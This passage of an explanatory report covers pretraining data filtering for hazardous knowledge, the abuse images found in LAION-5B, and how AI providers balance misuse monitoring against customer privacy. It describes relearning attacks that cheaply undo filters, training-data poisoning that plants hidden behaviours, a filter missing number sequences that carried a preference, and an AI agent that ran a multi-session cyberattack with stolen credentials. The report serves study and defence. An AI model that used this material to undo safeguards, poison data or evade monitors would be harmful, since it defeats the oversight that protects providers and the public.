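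Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, but the company's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that no Claude model uses the modules and that Anthropic isn't sure any ever will. The experiments measured how well the models predict text, which is an imperfect guide to what someone could do with the models' help.

### Larger models and cheaper attacks

The 2026 experiments on filtering used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance*. The largest models had 5 billion parameters in Roland and colleagues' experiments, 3 billion in Maiwald and colleagues', and 1.8 billion in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Leading models are far larger, so the best evidence about how filtering would affect them is the trend across model sizes.

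Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Removing tokens lets a developer cut one medical sentence from a news article and keep the rest. For the same loss of medical knowledge, it preserved more knowledge of biology. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models.

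That trend compares each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that their larger models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones. A developer who needs to keep a model below a fixed level of danger therefore can't assume that a filter that was sufficient for one model will be sufficient for a larger one.

Rathi and Radford's relearning results are less favourable to ordinary document filters than O'Brien and colleagues' are. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing token removal took 13 times as many as undoing RMU.

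Protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, are a harder case. Developers usually release the models' parameters. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data. The resulting models were worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, significantly so at the two largest sizes, but about as good on other proteins. Much of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, so the filter gave much less protection for other viral families. Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 and took well under 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

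In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtered knowledge harder to relearn. Besides filtering out medical text, they interrupted pretraining with steps that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. If that held for the protein models, the $80 attack would cost about $1,600, which would still not deter a serious attacker who had the data.

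### Developers who filter

Several developers report filtering the training data for models they have released. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), describes filtering harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, and ESM3-open, a protein model, left out viral material.

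*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much more modest form of filtering, which removes sexual content and personal data before pretraining, and leaves detection of individual harms to future models.

O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering pretraining data by 2025 had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they measured the effect. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. Without those details, anyone deciding whether to trust a downloaded model's filter has to test the model.

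### How much a filter must catch

On a test set of labelled documents, the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but these made up only 44% of the documents it flagged. That share was probably much lower on the real corpus. At a stricter setting, the two-stage filter flagged 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.4% for the blocklist alone. If the stricter classifications are correct, about eight of every nine documents that the blocklist removed were harmless. General test scores barely fell, but these tests might not reveal the loss of a specialised field of biology.

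Documents that a filter misses matter more if a few are enough to teach a model something. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied documents planted in training data to give a model a hidden bad behaviour. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the number of planted documents needed stayed nearly constant across these sizes.

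Suppose a corpus contains $n$ harmful documents and the model can see at most $k$ of them without learning the harmful behaviour. The filter's detection rate must then be at least

$$1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

If a corpus contains $n = 1{,}000$ harmful documents and the filter can miss $k = 100$ of them, a detection rate of 90% is enough. If the corpus and the number of harmful documents both grow 43-fold, $n$ is 43,000 and the filter has to catch 99.8%. Shilov and colleagues conclude that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers.

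This is probably too pessimistic for ordinary knowledge. If the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* missed 2% of the relevant documents, and the stricter filter's count is about right, roughly 70,000 stayed in the training data. The model still scored no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. Scattered facts about virology are evidently much harder to learn from a few documents than a deliberately planted behaviour. However, very large models learn more from each example, and Rathi and Radford worry that they might pick up dangerous skills from the few that the filter misses. In their own experiments, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective.

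Rathi and Radford found that a developer could make up for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively if the model was large enough, but this also reduced performance on everything else. In Anthropic's experiment, an aggressive filter reduced performance in chemistry and biology before other harmless subjects. Cybersecurity may be harder still to filter, because the skill of finding flaws is useful for both fixing and exploiting them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists attack and defence among the skills that filtering may be unable to separate.

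Even a perfect filter leaves text from which a model might work out what is missing. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on documents chosen to be in English, yet it picked up basic French from the few French words that some of them contained. Researchers don't yet know whether a model could assemble a dangerous skill in the same way from the science a filter allows, or how much better larger models would be at it.

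Mistakes in data filtering are also slower to correct than mistakes in an output classifier. Developers must either repeat much of the pretraining or remove the unwanted knowledge from the finished model, and later training easily undoes most such removals.

### Conduct that needs no special knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model doesn't need rare facts to insult someone or write a scam letter. They tested a small model that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to retrain for harmful purposes than an unfiltered model, and some prompts got harmful answers from it more easily than from the unfiltered one. Bengio and colleagues similarly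 conclude that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

Welbl and colleagues reduced toxic continuations by filtering the training data, though their output filter reduced them more. A model trained on fewer insults is less likely to produce one unprompted, but it has still learned the words and can be prompted to use them.

A model may also need some exposure to bad text to recognise and refuse it, but this doesn't seem to apply to knowledge. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others, the model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. They suggest that the model only had to tell unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones, whereas recognising an insult means judging how someone uses familiar words.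 However, the model trained without whole medical documents learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Pretraining filters would do little to stop the insurer's model from writing abusive letters or giving bad advice on claims. Output moderation is better suited to catching the abuse, because it is visible in the response.

### Images that are illegal to hold

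Some material causes harm before any model learns from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported finding images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to images with their captions. Developers had used it to train popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Moderating a generator's output would not remove the illegal images from the disks of everyone who had downloaded the dataset.

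Such images are hard to search for because most American institutions may not legally look at them, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The researchers instead used Microsoft's PhotoDNA to compare digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped confirm the results, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

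Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known abuse images, while SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports more than 1,000. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers examined only part of the dataset and could match only images that were already known.

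LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took its datasets offline while it investigated. In January 2024 its homepage still listed LAION-5B as under safety review (Gupta, 2024). Taking the datasets offline could not remove the copies people already had. David Thiel, who led the study, told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them. The Observatory asked people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or work with intermediaries to clean them.

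Developers could have acted sooner. Axios reports that some had been pointing out abuse images in online forums since April 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that Google built its Imagen generator on a LAION dataset and decided in 2022 not to release the generator, after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. A developer who checks for known abuse images before storing a dataset can avoid holding many of them, whereas a later check on the model cannot prevent this.

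## How much of a customer's data may a provider inspect?

Providers' software scans nearly everything customers send, even under strict privacy agreements. Those agreements mostly limit the provider's freedom to keep a copy afterwards or let its employees read the data.

These limits affect both checks because the stronger versions need more access. An auditor that judges a training dataset as a whole needs access to the whole file, and a filter that looks for patterns across conversations has to store some information about earlier ones.

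### Scanning, storing and reading

Suppose one of the insurer's letters mentions a claimant's depression. A program can scan the letter, score it for self-harm and discard it within a second. If the provider stores the letter, a thief could steal it or a court could order the provider to hand it over. An employee who reads the letter learns about a stranger's illness.

Under a zero data retention agreement, a provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them, but the agreement still allows scanning. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results for these customers, so it may know that a request looked like fraud without having kept the request itself.

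Customers need the provider's approval for these terms. Without it, according to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company usually keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and the logs may include prompts and responses.

On Azure, Microsoft uses software to look for signs of repeated abuse, and may then select a sample of the customer's exchanges for review. An AI model usually reviews the sample. Microsoft stores exchanges for human review, but not for review by the model. Human reviewers need a manager's approval and look up individual requests by number. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, they must also be located there. Approved customers can opt out of storage and human review. If the software later finds severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict their access or ask them to accept human review again.

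Images of child sexual abuse are an exception to all of OpenAI's privacy terms. The company scans images when customers submit them and keeps any that its classifier flags, so a person can check them. US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material.

### Terms for training files

A provider can discard a prompt after processing it, but it has to keep a training file at least until training ends. Microsoft and OpenAI make different promises about the file.

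Microsoft runs its two safety evaluations in private workspaces, each dedicated to one customer and located in the same region as the customer's other Azure resources. It records only whether the model is deployable. It also promises not to store training data for the evaluation, which means the evaluation creates no second copy of the uploaded file. The original stays encrypted in the customer's own Azure account until the customer deletes it.

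OpenAI keeps fine-tuning files and jobs until the customer deletes them, and zero data retention covers neither. The insurer could therefore have zero data retention for the letters it writes today while ten years of old letters remain on OpenAI's servers because nobody deleted the training file. Customers can avoid this by setting an expiry date when they upload a file. They can also check the letters first with the Moderation API, which keeps nothing, although passing that check doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will accept the file.

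OpenAI's strictest privacy terms protect prompts that arrive one at a time, but not a training file that holds thousands of letters. OpenAI needs the file for a few hours to run the training, but that doesn't explain why it keeps the file indefinitely by default. A provider could easily offer to delete each file when its job finishes.

Deleting a customer's training file promptly would make later safety checks harder. The auditor that Egler and colleagues tested did best when it used the training file to choose its questions. If a provider deletes the file and develops a better audit six months later, it can still question the tuned model, but without the file to guide its questions. The parameter comparison that Bao and colleagues developed would still work, because it doesn't use the file.

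The model keeps what it learned from the file even after the file is deleted. Tuned models can sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so the insurer should protect the model as carefully as it protects the letters.

### What privacy and secrecy rules allow

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts automated scanning as processing of personal data, even if the program keeps nothing. Under Article 28, a company that processes data for a customer may do so only on the customer's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) lists monitoring for abuse, trust and safety among the services for which OpenAI processes the data, so a customer who signs it has in effect instructed OpenAI to monitor.

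Under the same article, a company that starts to decide for itself why it processes the data becomes responsible for it in its own right and needs its own legal basis. Searching the insurer's traffic for stolen passwords plainly serves the insurer. It is less clear that the insurer's instructions are enough to justify a search for signs of a weapons programme, which serves the public.

Article 5 of the GDPR forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. It doesn't set a number of days, so a provider that stores traffic for 30 days should be able to explain why 10 wouldn't be enough.

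HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, works mainly through contracts. A health insurer must have a contract with any company that handles patients' records for it, and the contract limits what the company may do with them. The US health department's guidance on cloud services applies this even to a company that stores only encrypted records and has no key. Giving the customer the keys reduces what a provider can see, but doesn't exempt the provider from the law. HIPAA doesn't forbid storage itself. For example, OpenAI lets customers who have signed its healthcare addendum process patient data on eligible services under two of its arrangements that retain content.

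Professional secrecy rules focus more on who reads the data. Section 203 of Germany's criminal code makes it a crime for doctors, lawyers and the staff of private health, accident and life insurers to reveal clients' secrets without authority. They may share secrets with an outside service as far as the service requires, but must bind the people involved to secrecy. In the United States, the American Bar Association's model rules call for lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information. Both sets of rules can permit cloud software, but it is much harder to argue that using the software requires an AI company's employee to read a client's file when a classifier flags it.

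When customers tell a provider that they can't allow storage, the reason is therefore often contracts and procedures rather than an outright legal ban, though these can still be a serious obstacle. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that letting Anthropic store sensitive data would have meant that businesses had to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* likewise describes storage by the provider as awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

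### The 2026 dispute over stored traffic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day storage period for prompts and responses on every platform that offers these models. The company wanted to look for espionage, data extortion and other campaigns that can be detected only across many requests. The terms for older models did not change.

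By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If Anthropic's software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the software has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

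A week later, on 19 August, OpenAI took the opposite position and previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related exchanges while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a second version, still in development at the time, in which OpenAI stores the content and the customer controls the encryption keys. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns only the risk's category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to show OpenAI the content.

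Anthropic announced its own version on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which customers can keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyberattacks or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. It sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. In the meantime, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

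*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached public beta in late November. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), each flag becomes a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses and that the customer can feed into its usual security software. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic. Support for Microsoft's platform was still to come.

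OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September. Its current terms refer customers to an appendix of that paper, and list Private Safety Processing among the available options. They also include two arrangements that received less attention than the August preview. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. It may then store their content under one of these arrangements:

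| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who may read it after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | Anthropic or a cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with every privacy option | Customer | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer | Customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
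| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI | No OpenAI staff, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, if its classifiers flag the content | OpenAI staff |

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Even so, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are closer than they appeared in August, because each company now offers customer-held storage and can require storage on its own servers in some circumstances. Anthropic's customers also have to opt in separately to customer-held storage, using their own keys and fully automated review.

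The two arrangements still differ in what the provider learns. OpenAI gets the category and severity of each alert, which it can use to decide whether to cut off an account. Anthropic says its flags go to the customer. That is the right response if someone has stolen the insurer's password, but it achieves little if the people running the customer's company are planning a cyberattack. Providers approve the customers for these arrangements, which makes that case less likely, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic.

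### Whether detection needs the stored text

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of misuse spread across conversations. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without storing some information. That information may not have to include the customer's text.

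Suppose a classifier gives a request a score that is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. That is far too weak to justify any action. If the same account sends 20 such requests, and the scores are independent, the evidence multiplies to

$$1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300$$

If one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, the odds for this account rise to about 1 in 30, which is enough to justify a closer look. The provider needs to keep only one number per account, and Anthropic already keeps classifier results under zero data retention. A provider should therefore be able to detect some patterns of misuse without storing conversations.

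Houze's example is harder. A security employee might be as likely as an attacker to ask each question, so both scores give a ratio of 1, and their product is also 1. The evidence is in how the questions are connected, such as both being about the same company. To find that connection, the system has to keep the text or a fairly detailed summary, which may be almost as sensitive as the text.

A provider that stores text can also run an improved classifier on last week's traffic. It can compare an account's requests with that account's normal work, and might notice that someone has stolen a password.

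Real campaigns do spread across sessions. Pogorelec cites a threat report Anthropic published in September about an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This example supports looking across sessions, but not any particular storage period. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without claiming that 30 days is the right number, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose the length of the new system's rolling window.

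Neither company's announcement includes detection rates with and without stored text, so customers are accepting a definite loss of privacy for a benefit of unknown size. Customer-held storage reduces that loss, which is probably why both companies arrived at it within two weeks of each other.

### One file compared with continuous traffic

Judged by volume alone, scanning a training file once is much less intrusive than monitoring traffic for years. If the insurer trains a model on 10,000 old letters and then uses it to write 500 each working day, a 30-day log would contain roughly as many letters as the training file. Over a year of about 250 working days, the monitoring software would scan 125,000 letters.

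The insurer also has more control over the file than over its employees' prompts. It can choose the letters, remove names and policy numbers, and have a lawyer review the result before uploading it. Nobody does this for a prompt that an employee types in a hurry. Software that searches for patterns across conversations also has to link each person's requests, and may build a picture of that person's work or worries that a scan of old letters would not produce.

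One disadvantage of scanning the training file is that the claimants whose letters are in it can't avoid the scan by being careful about what they type. They wrote to the insurer years ago, and few of them could have expected their letters to train a model.

On balance, the single scan of the training file intrudes less than traffic monitoring, if the provider deletes the file after training. That doesn't justify replacing monitoring with screening, though. The tuned model's traffic will normally go through the same filters as anyone else's, so in practice the customer accepts both. A provider could reasonably offer lighter monitoring to a customer who allows a thorough audit of the training file. But a clean file doesn't show what the insurer's staff will ask the model, so the offer makes sense only if the provider is mainly worried about the training.

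### What a bare verdict costs

When Microsoft records only whether a tuned model is deployable, little can leak, but customers also have little evidence to support an appeal. Suppose Azure blocks the insurer's model for violence because the letters describe car accidents. The insurer would see the category in the error message and could tell Microsoft that the verdict is wrong, but Microsoft would have no record of the examples or responses that led to it. The insurer would have to submit the job again, and the second run might produce different responses.

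The lack of evidence also makes it harder to find out how often the check is wrong, because Microsoft can't review cases it hasn't kept. Customers who think their files were wrongly flagged may share them when they appeal, which would reveal some false positives. But Microsoft can learn almost nothing about the detection rate from appeals, because customers whose harmful files got through have no reason to report them.

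Reviews of live traffic have the same problem. Anthropic argues that human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the reviewer works for the customer, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the monitored content to train its models or classifiers. A hundred insurers might therefore each clear the same false alarm about car accidents without any change to the classifier.

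Gogia thinks zero data retention moves the work of investigation to the customer without reducing it. A large bank has a security team that can handle more alerts and is already cleared to read the bank's confidential files. A company with 30 employees may have nobody to investigate alerts, so it may ignore them and let the detected misuse continue.

Providers could make appeals easier without keeping any content. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one letter does. When a provider rejects a file, it could keep the file's hash, the version of the classifier and the line numbers of the flagged examples. If the customer appeals and uploads the file again, the provider can use the hash to check that the file is unchanged, run the same version of the classifier and find the same lines, which people would read only if the customer agreed. This would help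 honest customers whose files were rejected by mistake, but it wouldn't help a provider find harmful files it had accepted.

### Checking data that employees cannot read

A customer who holds the encryption key can withdraw the provider's access later, but until then the provider's software can still read the data. For example, OpenAI offers a key management service in which the customer's key always stays outside OpenAI's systems. The customer also gives OpenAI a role that is allowed to encrypt and decrypt with the key, because a model can't answer an encrypted prompt and a classifier can't score one. The customer has to trust that employees can't use the same access to read the data.

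Confidential computing is meant to replace some of that trust with a technical check. The provider runs its safety software in a protected part of a processor, whose memory even the machine's owner can't normally read. As the software loads, the chip computes its hash and signs a statement containing it, a step called remote attestation. The customer compares this hash with the hash of a program it has approved, and releases the key only if they match. The approved program might output only a category and a severity score, so an employee who wanted to see the letters would have to change the program, and the hash would no longer match.

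Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on this kind of infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that it can provide stronger guarantees than policy alone and that these guarantees can be audited, but also calls it an open area of exploration. The remaining difficulties include appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because a provider that improves its classifier every week also changes the hash every week. The customer must then either approve each version, which few customers are equipped to judge, or approve them automatically, which removes much of the protection.

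Attestation already works on a large scale for ordinary AI requests. Apple has used it since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles some requests from its phones and computers. A device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection. Those servers delete each request after answering it, so Apple's system doesn't test monitoring that must keep a record of earlier requests. Attestation also requires customers to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in protected processors.

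A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. It lets someone prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the input data. In principle, the insurer could publish the hash of its training file, then prove that a given classifier had passed every letter in the file and that a particular model was trained on it. The provider of a fine-tuning service has less use for this, because it needs the file to train the model. Such proofs would be more useful for an open-weight model that a hospital had tuned on its own machines and wanted to share.

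Proofs about training are still far too slow for an ordinary fine-tuning job. Kaizen, a proof system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. A language model with 7 billion parameters is 700 times as large, and if the time grew in proportion, a single step would take about a week. Newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to keep up.

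Neither method improves the classifier it protects. A content filter would miss the number sequences that transmitted a preference for owls whether or not it ran inside a protected processor, and the insurer could produce a valid proof that the sequences had passed the filter.
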